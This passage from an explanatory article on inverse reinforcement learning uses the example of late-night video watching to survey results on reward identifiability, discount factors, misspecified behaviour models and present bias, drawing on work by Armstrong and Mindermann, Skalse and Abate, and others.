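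The evenings before a later start then provide a check. If the log-odds on those evenings don't lie halfway between the other two, no single pair of w and c fits all three, and one of the observer's assumptions is wrong. For example, w would vary between evenings if the person watched better videos at weekends.

The method also assumes that the reward for watching doesn't depend on what happens next. Suppose that the person gets a thrill worth 9 from staying up when they know they will be tired the next morning, and that the video is worth 1. Before a free morning, both the thrill and the tiredness disappear, and the person still watches on 73 evenings out of 100. An observer would conclude that a tired morning has a reward of 0, when its reward is −10. This is potential shaping in its original form, with the 9 attached to the step into the tired morning and not to the video. As Cao and colleagues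 recount, Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that shaping of this kind preserves the best policies in every environment, so changing the person's circumstances cannot reveal it. Cao and colleagues exclude it by assuming that the reward depends only on the state and the action. That seems reasonable for videos, though perhaps less so for gambling or dangerous driving.

### Varying the environment

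Cao and colleagues prove a general version of the free-morning argument. Suppose two people have the same reward function but discount at different rates, or face different consequences for the same actions. If their situations differ enough, at most one reward function fits both policies, apart from an added constant. An observer who sees only one policy can choose any value for each state and find a reward function that fits. Seeing both policies narrows the choice, because both sets of values must lead to the same reward function.

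Rolland and colleagues turned "differ enough" into a test that a computer can run. For each action, the observer places the matrices I − γ₁T₁ and I − γ₂T₂ side by side, where T₁ and T₂ contain the transition probabilities in the two environments, and then stacks the results. With n states, the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the rank of the stacked matrix (the number of independent columns) is 2n − 1. The 2n columns correspond to the unknown state values, and the rank is one less than 2n because the constant can't be recovered. The test extends to three or more people.

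Different discount factors are sometimes enough on their own to tell the rewards apart. If someone with the same tastes discounts by 0.5 instead of 0.9, their log-odds are w − 0.5c, which is 1 for the first pair of rewards and 5 for w = 10 and c = 10. Rolland and colleagues show that fully recovering the reward from two discount factors requires actions that differ enough in where they lead. An observer would also have to find two people with identical tastes and know how patient each of them is, which is much harder than waiting for Saturday.

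Amin and Singh let the observer design the environments. In one of their examples, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. It would take the same route whether only x is rewarding or another square, y, is also rewarding but less so. A second maze with the walls in different places shows that y is rewarding too, and a third shows that the agent prefers y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11.

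Amin and Singh give a systematic method for an observer who can rearrange the environment without limit. It first finds the best and worst states by making the agent choose between pairs, which eliminates half the remaining candidates each time. Then, in every other state, it offers the agent a choice between staying there and taking a gamble between the best state and the worst. The next gamble has worse odds if the agent accepts and better odds if it refuses. The odds at which the agent switches show where the state lies between worst and best. The number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states, so about twenty would be enough to place a hundred states to within one per cent of the range.

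Amin and Singh simulated a more limited experimenter, who could only build walls in a 10-by-10 maze. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. Even the best of the hundred single mazes they tried left the inferred reward of at least one square wrong by more than 5. These agents were perfect optimisers, however, and nobody can offer a person a coin toss between the best and worst situations of their life.

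Small differences between environments also give poor estimates. Cao and colleagues warn that errors in the estimated policies can grow when the observer solves for the reward. Suppose that a slightly later start reduces the chance of a tired morning from 100 to 90 per cent. The log-odds then rise by only 0.09c, so an error of 0.1 in measuring this rise becomes an error of 1.1 in c. Even measuring the rise to within 0.1 takes about a thousand evenings of each kind.

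Restricting the possible rewards can also make the reward identifiable. Rolland and colleagues show that the reward is easier to identify if it is a weighted sum of a few known features. If the only features are watching a video and waking up tired, normal and free mornings together determine both weights exactly. But this assumes that nothing else about the day matters. A bad restriction can make the reward identifiable but wrong. If only states can carry rewards, as in Amin and Singh's model, and the only states are an evening, a tired morning and a rested one, then w must be zero. The equation then gives c = −1.11, which would mean the person stays up because they enjoy being tired.

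### Other people's rewards

The person may also stay up for somebody else's sake. If their flatmate likes company, log-odds of 1 could reflect the person's own pleasure in the video, the flatmate's pleasure, or some of each. If the person is staying up partly for the flatmate, an observer who counts all of it as the person's own welfare will overestimate how much the person enjoys the video.

Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, separate a person's own rewards from their concern for others by observing them in different groups. In their model, a person acts on their own reward plus λ times the average reward of the others in the group. A λ of 0 describes someone who ignores other people, 1 describes someone who counts their average reward as much as their own, and a negative λ describes someone who wants them to do badly.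 They prove that if the observer sees everyone in two groups that behave differently enough, the behaviour determines each person's λ exactly and their own rewards up to a constant. Forming these groups requires only one more person than each group contains. For instance, if two of three flatmates are at home each evening, everyone can appear in two different pairs.

They tested a Bayesian method that first estimates what the agents do and then looks for rewards under which that behaviour is nearly optimal. In random games with three players and 512 states, the error in λ was 0.35 when all the observations came from one group and 0.02 when the same number came from four groups, on a scale where random guessing scores 1. In a simulated kitchen with slightly spiteful chefs, the error in the chefs' own rewards fell from 0.23 to 0.02.

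Villin and Dimitrakakis also used the inferred rewards to build an artificial partner for a chef, and increased the weight it gave to the chef's reward. The chef did no better as this weight increased, and sometimes did worse, when the rewards came from an existing method that did not separate the chefs' own aims from their spite. When the rewards came from their own method, the chef benefited almost as much as from a partner that knew the true rewards.

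The agents in all these experiments were computer programs that fitted the model's assumptions. They knew one another's rewards and cared equally about whoever was present. A person who would stay up for their partner but not for a flatmate doesn't fit the model, because changing who is present would also change their λ.

### The discount factor

So far the observer has known that the discount factor is 0.9. The observer could not have inferred this from the log alone, because for any policy and any discount factor below 1, Cao and colleagues' formula gives a reward function that fits.

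Even observing behaviour before free mornings doesn't separate the discount factor, γ, from the loss caused by a tired morning, c. Suppose that the log-odds are 10 before a free morning and 1 before a normal one. The prospect of tiredness then lowers them by 9, so γc = 9. The person might have a discount factor of 0.9 and lose 10 from a tired morning, or have a discount factor of 0.5 and lose 18. They would behave identically in either case, but would be much worse off on a tired morning in the second.

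The observer has to change the delay to separate patience from the size of the cost. Suppose on some days the tiredness comes one step later, because the person can sleep in but has to work that evening. The log-odds are then w − γ²c, which is 1.9 for the patient person and 5.5 for the impatient one. This calculation relies on exponential discounting, so it gives misleading answers about people whose impatience is concentrated on the present.

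Most IRL researchers assume a discount factor. Zheng (2023), in *Learning the Discount Factor in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, knew of only one earlier project that had tried to estimate it together with the reward. Zheng estimated both for wild vervet monkeys choosing between feeding platforms, and concluded that monkeys foraging alone were farsighted and valued only their preferred food. When they had a competitor, how much they valued the future depended on their social status.

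This doesn't contradict Cao and colleagues, because Zheng assumed that the reward depended only on the type of food and the distance travelled. With so few unknowns, the same food at different distances can show how much the monkey discounts a delay. The estimate therefore depends on having chosen the right features. Zheng also found that the function measuring how well each guess fits the data is neither concave nor convex, so a step-by-step search can stop before it finds the best fit.

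### When the candidates agree

An observer does not always need to choose between the candidates. Skalse and Abate prove that if the person really follows the Boltzmann rule, all the rewards that fit their behaviour rank every possible policy in the same order, provided that the environment and the discount factor stay the same. For example, an app that tells people whether to watch another video on a work night can give the same advice to someone with w = 1 and c = 0 and someone with w = 10 and c = 10, because watching is better by 1 for both.

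The guarantee is weaker if the observer assumes perfect choice. The candidate rewards then have the same best policies, but usually rank the others differently. If the person can watch no videos, one or three, and always watches one, the observer can infer that watching one is best, but not whether watching three is better or worse than watching none. The observer would need to know that if watching one were no longer an option.

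The agreement also ends when circumstances change. Suppose the employer is considering a start late enough to prevent tiredness altogether. A person with w = 1 and c = 0 would gain nothing from it, while a person with w = 10 and c = 10 would gain about 9 units an evening, because they could watch almost every night without getting tired. Both behave the same way under the old hours, so the employer cannot tell from their behaviour whether the change is worth making.

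Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies identically, to a maximum of 1. They show that two rewards that fit the original behaviour equally well can be at a distance of 1 if the observer applies the inferred reward with even a slightly different discount factor or in an environment with slightly different transitions. For the discount factor, the only exception is an environment in which actions have no effect on what happens next.

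This is because shaping can be as large as the observer likes. Every candidate satisfies w = 1 + 0.9c, so an observer who evaluates the late night with a discount factor of 0.91 gets w − 0.91c = 1 − 0.01c. If c, the penalty for a tired morning, is above 100, this is negative and the advice changes from watching to going to bed. These are worst cases, and an observer with independent evidence that c is below 100 can rule them out and still advise watching.

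A larger change in the discount factor needs a tighter limit. Someone judging the person's welfare may decide that tomorrow morning matters as much as tonight, however the person weighs them at eleven in the evening. The late night is then worth w − c, or 1 − 0.1c, so it is good for the person if c, the harm from a tired morning, is less than 10 and bad for them if it is more. Both cases fit a log of work nights equally well.

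## Separating what people want from how they choose

An observer who knows how a person chooses can narrow the person's reward to a set of candidates, and can narrow that set further by watching the person on evenings before free mornings. Both steps rely on the second premise, that the observer knows the behaviour model. Now suppose the observer doesn't know it.

The person watches another video on 73 work nights out of 100, and a tired morning is worth −3 to them. If they plan with a discount factor of 0.9, the video must be worth 3.7 to them. But perhaps at eleven at night they barely think about the morning, and give it a weight of only 0.3. A video worth 1.9 would then produce the same 73 late nights. If the morning deserves its full weight of 0.9, a late night is 1 unit better than an early one in the first case and 0.8 units worse in the second, so the same behaviour calls for opposite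 advice in the two cases.

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. An observer who attributes the missed deadline to random error cannot tell whether the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. An observer who assumes the student gives too much weight to the near future might conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing. A machine acting on that conclusion could delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

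Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised the problem in a 2015 blog post, *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. Shah and colleagues cite it for the worry that we cannot infer what someone wants even from unlimited data, because a different reward combined with a different bias always fits the same data.

### Any reward fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, made the worry precise. They call the behaviour model a *planner*, a function p that maps reward functions to policies. They assume the observer knows the person's policy π perfectly, including what the person would do in situations that never arise. A planner p and a reward function R are *compatible* with the policy if p(R) = π, and the observer must find the right compatible pair.

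Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner makes the two compatible. To prove it, let the planner return the observed policy whatever reward function it is given. A person who stays up every night watching videos might therefore love them, hate them or care only about something unrelated.

Comparing evenings before free mornings with work nights can separate a taste for videos from indifference to tiredness if the observer holds the planner, the model of how the person chooses, fixed across both. An unrestricted planner can differ between the two kinds of evening, so every reward can be paired with a planner that fits the observed behaviour, and the comparison no longer helps.

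Probabilities do not fill the gap either. The probability of the policy under a given reward is

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p)

where the sum runs over planners. The observer cannot calculate this without P(p), which is a view about how people are likely to choose. Armstrong and Mindermann see here an instance of David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption.

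Armstrong and Mindermann also ask how much an assistant could lose by acting without knowing the reward. The *regret* of a policy is the gap between its value and the value of the best policy, both measured by the person's actual reward. They apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever policy the assistant follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret possible.

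Every reward function R has an opposite, −R. If a policy has value V under R, its regret, or shortfall from the best policy, is V_max − V under R and V − V_min under −R. The two regrets add up to V_max − V_min, so at least one of them must be half of that or more. Suppose a late night is either 1 unit better than an early one or 1 unit worse. An assistant that always sends the person to bed risks a regret of 1. Tossing a coin gives an expected regret of 0.5 in both cases, and no other rule has a better worst case. This bound covers every conceivable reward, including rewards for being miserable, so an assistant with any sensible view of what people like can expect to do better.

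### Why simplicity does not settle it

When several explanations fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main claim is that this preference does not identify the right planner and reward. They measure the complexity of a planner-reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it (its Kolmogorov complexity). They then compare the pair that people would find reasonable with three *degenerate* ones. For a person who always watches another video, these pairs are as follows.

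| Planner | Reward function | Implied account of the late nights |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: returns the observed policy for any reward | 0 everywhere | Nothing matters to the person |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | The person wants exactly what they do |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | The person always does what they like least |

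Each pair reproduces the policy perfectly. Each is also nearly as simple as any compatible pair can be, for the following reason.

1. Take the shortest program for any compatible pair, including the reasonable one.
2. Add an instruction to apply the planner to the reward function. The program now outputs the person's policy.
3. Add an instruction that builds a degenerate pair from the policy, such as "give 1 to whatever action the policy takes".

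If the added instructions are short, a degenerate pair is at most slightly more complex than the simplest compatible pair.

A fourth alternative is more troubling because it looks less contrived. It reverses the sign of every reward in the reasonable pair and replaces the planner with one that pursues the opposite of whatever reward it receives. These changes add only two minus signs to the program, and they cancel, so the behaviour stays the same. Someone who likes videos, dislikes tiredness and plans carelessly becomes someone who dislikes videos, likes tiredness and carelessly pursues what they dislike.

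Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward fits any policy and that the degenerate pairs are compatible with the policy. They call their first statements about simplicity "semi-formal" because these refer to a "reasonable" programming language, which has no agreed definition. In a language built for the purpose, the program for the right pair could be a single character. They then prove precise versions for languages in which the added instructions increase the program's length by at most a constant c. In such languages, the degenerate pairs are within c of the minimum length, and the reversed pair is within c of the original.

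They conjecture, but do not prove, that the reasonable pair is much more complex than the degenerate ones, and they give three arguments. First, a reasonable pair must specify the size of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A planner has to contain such details. Second, people disagree about what is rational, both across and within cultures, and sometimes change their minds when they hear an argument. Choosing one verdict adds information that the policy does not contain. Third, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple method of separating wants from mistakes without finding one.

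The conjecture matters because a difference "within c" can still be large. An observer who uses the standard simplicity prior halves a pair's probability for each extra bit in its program, so a gap of 20 bits means odds of about a million to one. If the reasonable pair were the simplest by 20 bits, the prior would select it without contradicting the proved results. The conjecture rules out such an advantage over the degenerate pairs. The reversed pair does not depend on the conjecture in the same way, because two minus signs add few bits in any ordinary programming language and brevity does not favour wanting things over avoiding them.

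Changing the measure of simplicity does not obviously help. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that a measure that also counts running time still favours the indifferent pair. Requiring only the reward function to be simple also favours that pair, because no reward function is simpler than zero, while requiring only the planner to be simple favours the greedy pair.

### Assumptions that people already share

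IRL can still work in practice, because every method starts from an assumption about how people choose. But the results show that fitting the planner and the reward together without such an assumption won't reveal what a person wants, however much behaviour is recorded. Accurate predictions of behaviour also can't justify an inferred reward, since the degenerate pairs predict just as well.

People still judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time, and often agree. When someone walks into a glass door, observers assume it was a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the theorem applies to human observers too, so people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions*, meaning beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They suggest that further research look for a small set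 of such assumptions from which an observer could infer the rest.

One possible way to separate what people want from how they choose is to look at how they reach a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who calls Bob's bet in a poker game. She may want to win his money and judge from the cards that she will, or she may want to flatter him by losing and judge from his confident manner that he has the better hand. She would call in either case. If an observer could see that Alice estimated her chance of winning from the cards and called because it was above a half, the first explanation would be far more natural. But identifying which process in Alice's head represents "chance of winning" also requires an assumption.

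The choice of pair matters most when somebody can alter the behaviour. Suppose a video app starts autoplaying the next episode, and the person's late nights rise from 40 in a hundred to 73. An observer who assumes people always choose well must conclude that autoplay gave the person something they value, while one who holds the reward fixed can conclude that it made them choose worse. Armstrong and Mindermann call the second case *overriding* the person's reward, which they define as putting someone in a situation where their own behaviour leads to high regret.

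A more practical approach is to begin with tasks where the reward is known. If someone is trying to win at chess, the observer can learn from their losing moves how they plan, and use that knowledge when the goal is unclear. This assumes that people plan the same way in both settings, but someone who thinks ten moves ahead in chess may not think about the next morning when deciding when to go to bed. It also assumes that the observer knows the reward in the first task. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) used simulated people in *Human irrationality* because experimenters who ask people for their rewards still need a view about which biases affect the answers.

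### Learning the bias from data

Shah and colleagues tested whether a machine could learn how a person plans instead of assuming it. They simulated twelve kinds of person moving around 14-by-14 grids, each with seven squares that had a reward or a penalty. One kind planned perfectly. Others looked only a few steps ahead, gave too much weight to the near future, or misjudged the risk of slipping into the wrong square. The remaining six had the same planning habits with random errors added. A neural network modelled the planning, and the machine could adjust either the network or the rewards until the predicted behaviour matched the observed behaviour.

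Shah and colleagues trained a neural network in two ways. In the first, they gave it 7,000 policies with their rewards, from which it learned the planner, and then used it to infer the rewards behind another 1,000 policies. In the second, they gave it no true rewards. They trained it to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together. This built in the normative assumption that people are close to optimal. To score an inferred reward, they computed the best behaviour for it and measured how much of the maximum true reward that behaviour earned.

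| How the machine obtained the planner | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed perfect choice | 67% |
| Assumed Boltzmann choice | 80% |
| Learned it from tasks with known rewards | 90% |
| Started near optimal, then learned planner and rewards together | 86% |
| Learned planner and rewards together from scratch | 3% |

The result in the last row is what we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. The version in that row also best predicted behaviour when the researchers moved the walls. For the perfect planner, it predicted 72 per cent of actions, compared with 64 per cent for the version that started near optimal. Choosing between the two by predictive accuracy would therefore have favoured the version whose rewards were almost worthless.

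Shah and colleagues were lukewarm about the versions that succeeded. When the demonstrator was perfect, replacing the neural network with an exact planning calculation raised the score from about 87 to 98 per cent, and they concluded that the network's inaccuracy far outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. That conclusion holds for the six kinds of demonstrator who made no random errors. Among the six who did, learning from known rewards beat the exact calculation for five, often by a wide margin. Better planning networks would reduce the accuracy lost by learning the bias, but this method relies on 7,000 known reward functions, which are not available for real people.

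### When the behaviour model is slightly wrong

No model of a person's behaviour is perfect, so in practice we need to know how much an error in the model matters. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors the three standard models tolerate. They assume the observer has unlimited data, and ask when the inferred reward still has the same best policies as the true reward, or ranks all policies in the same order.

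| Assumed model | Gets the best policies right if | Gets the whole ranking right if |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect choice | the model is exactly right | never guaranteed |
| Boltzmann choice | the person takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | the person follows the Boltzmann rule with any noise scale |
| Maximum causal entropy | no simple condition | the person follows the model with any weight on randomness |

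Boltzmann choice is the safest of the three assumptions. Under it, an observer can misjudge how often the person makes mistakes, and even which mistakes are more likely, and still recommend the right bedtime. This holds only if the person's most common action is also the best one. Someone who stays up on 73 nights but would be better off in bed doesn't meet that condition, so the observer may recommend the wrong bedtime to the people whose impulses matter most.

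Skalse and Abate also prove that, if rewards are unrestricted, none of the standard models tolerates wrong beliefs about the consequences of actions, and none tolerates a wrong discount factor unless actions do not affect what happens next. The discount factor result surprised them because researchers tend to pick that factor somewhat arbitrarily. But these theorems require the best policies to match exactly, and Skalse and Abate expected a nearly correct discount factor to give nearly correct results.

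Two years later, in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) replaced the pass-or-fail test with the distance between the inferred and true reward functions, on the scale from 0 to 1. They reached the less reassuring conclusion that very mild errors in the behaviour model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, had reached a more hopeful conclusion, but they first prove that when actions vary continuously, an arbitrarily small error in the observer's model of a person can lead the observer to infer a badly wrong reward. The proof uses a deliberately adversarial example in which the simulated person behaves exactly as the observer expects, except for overrating a tiny range of actions around the ones that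 appear in the data.

Hong and colleagues then show that errors stay in proportion under two conditions. One is that a single reward fits the behaviour best. The other, *strong log-concavity*, roughly means that as a reward rises, an action that has become less attractive does not become attractive again. Under these conditions,

E[(inferred reward − true reward)²] ≤ (2/c) × D

where the rewards are the numbers the observer is trying to estimate. D measures how far the person's choice probabilities are from the observer's model, averaged over the situations that the person meets. The constant c, which is unrelated to the one for program length, measures how sharply the fit worsens as the guess moves away from the best one.

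The video example shows when c is large enough to be useful. Suppose that the only unknown is the reward for the video and that, given the true reward, the observer's model predicts late nights 70 per cent of the time when the actual figure is 73 per cent. The observer overestimates the reward by 0.15, which is harmless. But if the model predicts 99 per cent and the actual figure is 99.9 per cent, the observer overestimates the reward by 2.3, which could reverse the advice even though the prediction was off by less than one percentage point. When people almost always make the same choice, a slightly inaccurate model can therefore lead to a large error in the inferred reward.

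Hong and colleagues also bound D for someone who discounts too steeply. The bound shrinks in proportion to the error in the discount factor, but it can be very loose. If the observer assumes a discount factor of 0.9 and the person in the example uses 0.8, D is about 0.008, while the bound is 80. The bound guarantees that an accurate enough model will work, but it doesn't indicate how accurate the model has to be.

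Hong and colleagues' experiments were more encouraging than the bound. In simulated grids with shortsighted or overconfident agents, the reward error grew no faster than D. They also collected data from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate the players and treated it as the true human policy. As they mixed more of this policy into the observer's model, the inferred reward steadily improved.

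The unknown reward in that game was one number, the position of the landing pad, and the researchers knew the right answer. This largely explains why the two pairs of conclusions differ. Skalse and Abate let the reward be anything, so a small error in the behaviour model can lead the observer to infer a very different reward. Hong and colleagues rule out that ambiguity by assumption. Skalse and Abate object to that assumption, and also to measuring error by the numerical difference between rewards, because two rewards can be numerically close and still rank every option in opposite orders. The second objection is weaker when the noise scale fixes the units, since confusing options with nearly equal rewards does little harm. The first is harder to answer. An observer who already knows almost everything about a person's reward can tolerate a slightly wrong behaviour model, but an observer starting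 from a log of someone's evenings usually knows far less.

### What mistakes can reveal

Using the wrong model of how a biased person chooses can be worse than making no inference at all. Chan and colleagues simulated people who departed from perfect choice in eight ways, including shortsightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control. When the observer wrongly assumed Boltzmann choice, its conclusions about what these people wanted could be further from the truth than its guess before seeing any behaviour.

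When the observer knew the bias, however, biased people often revealed more about their rewards than perfect planners did. In 20 randomly generated decision problems, this happened for every kind of bias except a distorted sense of gains and losses, as long as the bias had a suitable strength and the observer saw enough behaviour.

A perfect planner may do the same thing for many different rewards. In one of Chan and colleagues' simulations, a driver has to join a lane of traffic and may care a little or a lot about speed. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between the other cars however much speed matters, so an observer learns almost nothing about the driver's reward. A driver who plans three steps ahead merges if speed matters little, but swerves off the road to overtake if it matters a lot. The observer then gains about half of the information needed to identify the reward. Chan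 and colleagues also prove that in some decision problems an observer can learn nothing about the reward from perfect behaviour, but can identify it completely from a biased person's behaviour.

The same thing can happen at bedtime. Suppose staying up to watch a video is worth either 1 or 2, and the tired morning that follows is worth −3. A perfect planner with a discount factor of 0.9 goes to bed in both cases, because the morning counts for −2.7. Someone with a discount factor of 0.5 goes to bed if the video is worth 1 but stays up if it is worth 2, because the morning counts for only −1.5. An observer who knows about this impatience can learn from a late night that the video is worth 2 to the person, and that they would have been better off in bed. Whether the impatient person's behaviour is more informative depends on which values the observer wants to distinguish. If the video were worth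 either 2 or 3, only the perfect planner's behaviour would distinguish the two cases, because the impatient person would stay up in both.

Chan and colleagues caution that an observer needs a precise model of the bias to learn more from a biased person than from a perfect planner. A rough model can still be much better than assuming Boltzmann choice, which treats mistakes as noise. They simulated people who ignored everything beyond a fixed number of steps, and gave the observer a model in which people discount the future too steeply. They also tested the reverse pairing. In both cases the observer assumed the wrong kind of shortsightedness but still inferred the rewards more accurately than by assuming Boltzmann choice.

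## Impulse as present bias

To learn from a person's mistakes, an observer needs a specific model of those mistakes. The most common model of impulse keeps one reward function and changes how the person weights it over time. At breakfast, the video and the tired morning are both in the future, and the person weights them about equally. At eleven at night, the person gives the video full weight and the tired morning much less, because it is still in the future. Economists call this extra weight on whatever happens now *present bias*. Other researchers model the person as having two competing rewards, but one reward with distorted weights is simpler and already explains why people make plans and then abandon them.

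### Discounting that depends on distance

A *discount function* d(t) gives the weight of a reward that arrives t steps from now. Exponential discounting sets d(t) = γᵗ. The two usual alternatives are:

- hyperbolic discounting, d(t) = 1/(1 + kt), where a larger k means more impatience
- quasi-hyperbolic discounting, d(0) = 1 and d(t) = bγᵗ for every later step, where the present-bias factor b lies between 0 and 1

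Economists usually write b as β and γ as δ. Their β is unrelated to the noise scale. If b is 1, quasi-hyperbolic discounting is the same as exponential discounting.

| Steps from now | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, γ = 0.9 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Quasi-hyperbolic, b = 0.5 and γ = 0.9 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.36 |

Each exponential weight is a fixed fraction of the one before it. The hyperbolic weights fall by half over the first step but only by a quarter between steps 2 and 3. The quasi-hyperbolic weights fall sharply once, between now and the next step, and then decline at the exponential rate.

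Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give an example of hyperbolic discounting with k = 1, where the value of a reward is divided by one plus the delay in days. A person takes 100 dollars now over 110 tomorrow, because the 110 is worth only 55 to them today. If the same sums are 30 and 31 days away, the person prefers the 110, because 110/32 is slightly more than 100/31. When the thirtieth day arrives, they change their mind and take the 100.

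Skalse and Abate (2025) note in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* that exponential discounting is the only kind that never causes such a reversal. The choice between a reward at step t and a larger one a step later depends on the ratio d(t+1)/d(t). Only exponential discounting keeps this ratio the same for every t, so under any other kind, the preference between some pairs of rewards reverses as they get closer.

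### Buying a gym membership

Skalse and Abate illustrate the problem with a person at a gym who discounts hyperbolically with a k of 1. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16, enjoying the benefits 30, and going home 0. Before the person buys anything, the plan to buy, exercise and enjoy the benefits is worth

−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1

which is better than going home. Once they have paid, exercise is the next step and counts in full. The rest of the plan is then worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they would rather go home. Their rewards are the same as before and they have learned nothing new.

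What the person does depends on how they deal with their own changes of mind. Skalse and Abate distinguish three kinds of chooser.

| Chooser | Behaviour at the gym | Value as seen from the start |
|---|---|---|
| *Resolute*: keeps to the plan that looked best at the start | Buys a membership and exercises | 1 |
| *Naive*: makes a new plan at every step and expects to follow it | Buys a membership and goes home | −1 |
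| *Sophisticated*: foresees correctly what they will choose later | Goes home without buying | 0 |

Under exponential discounting, all three do the same thing. Under hyperbolic discounting, the sophisticated chooser saves the fee but still doesn't exercise. But they would gain from a contract that fines them 2 for skipping the session. Exercising (−1) would then be better than going home (−2), so they could rely on themselves to exercise. A naive chooser would see no need for the fine.

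An observer who assumes perfect choice and exponential discounting would misread both choosers. The naive chooser pays for a membership and doesn't use it, so the observer must conclude that this chooser doesn't mind paying, or even enjoys it. The sophisticated chooser never buys one, so the observer concludes that exercise isn't worth the trouble to them, although its undiscounted rewards add up to 13.

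Skalse and Abate prove that, in any problem that is certain to end, a hyperbolic discounter who compares two policies from far enough ahead prefers the one with the higher undiscounted total reward. A quasi-hyperbolic discounter only has to compare plans one step ahead to rank them as an exponential discounter would, because the present-bias factor b then multiplies every reward equally.

### Two people who stay up equally late

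Quasi-hyperbolic weights are easy to apply to the evenings. Watching and going to bed both lead to the same next evening, so the person's expectations about later evenings don't affect tonight's choice, and naive and sophisticated choosers behave alike. With a noise scale of 1, the log-odds of watching on a work night are

w − bγc

where w is again the reward for the video and c the cost of a tired morning. Suppose two people both have a γ of 0.9 and both get 10 from the video. One has no present bias and loses 10 from a tired morning. The other has a present-bias factor of 0.5 and loses 20.

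| | No present bias (b = 1, c = 10) | Present bias (b = 0.5, c = 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of watching before a normal start | 1 | 1 |
| Log-odds before a free morning | 10 | 10 |
| Log-odds if the tiredness comes one step later | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Log-odds if the person chooses at breakfast | 0.9 | −3.6 |
| Long-run value of a late night, w − γc | 1 | −8 |

Both watch on 73 of 100 work nights. If we judge by γ alone, a late night makes the first person 1 unit better off and the second 8 units worse off.

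Free mornings don't help the observer tell the two people apart. Without the tiredness, the log-odds are w for both, so the observer learns only that bγc is 9 by comparing these nights with work nights. Delaying the tiredness by one step reduces this to 8.1, from which the observer can correctly infer that γ is 0.9. But an observer who assumes exponential discounting will then estimate the cost of a tired morning as 10 for both people, which is half the true cost for the second.

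A choice made at breakfast does separate them. The video and the tired morning are then both in the future, so present bias reduces the weight of both, and the log-odds become b(γw − γ²c). The first person chooses a late night on about 71 mornings out of 100, and the second on about 3. Given the other observations, these log-odds equal 9b − 8.1, so the observer can solve for b and then for c. This assumes the person chooses as carefully at breakfast as at eleven.

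The person must also choose directly between the two evenings, and the choice must be binding. An offer to lock their phone at eleven is a different test, because its appeal depends on what they expect to do without it. A sophisticated person with a b of 0.5 expects to stay up on 73 nights out of 100, so at breakfast the lock is worth about 0.73 × 3.6 = 2.6 to them. A naive person expects to follow the breakfast plan and stay up on only 3, so the lock is worth about 0.1 to them. Both figures treat the noise as mistakes, not as good reasons missing from the log. Turning down the lock therefore doesn't show that someone has no present bias.

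### Inferring the bias along with the preference

Evans and colleagues tried to infer present bias from ordinary behaviour, without asking anyone to choose in advance. In their main example, Alice sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and eats there instead. An identical doughnut shop was closer to where she started, so her route makes little sense whichever food she prefers. One explanation is that she prefers the café from a distance but is naive, so she didn't expect to be tempted. Beth has similar tastes but is sophisticated, so she expects the temptation and takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

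Evans and colleagues wrote a program that simulates such people. Each simulated person follows the Boltzmann rule and discounts hyperbolically. A naive person predicts their own later choices using the discount weights that apply now, while those choices are still some way off. A sophisticated person restarts the discounting at each later step, as they will when they get there. Each restaurant gives one reward on arrival and another a step later, so a doughnut can be attractive at first and disappointing afterwards.

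The program then applies Bayes' theorem to many combinations of rewards, beliefs, discount rate, noise and type of chooser (naive, sophisticated or not discounting at all), and calculates how plausible each is given the observed route. It infers from Alice's route that either her choices are very noisy or she is naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the doughnuts, because she set off for it, but not by enough to resist them.

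Beth's route has another possible explanation if the observer doesn't know what she believes. Suppose a noodle shop further along her route is closed. She may have been avoiding doughnuts, or she may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed. The program doesn't rule out either explanation.

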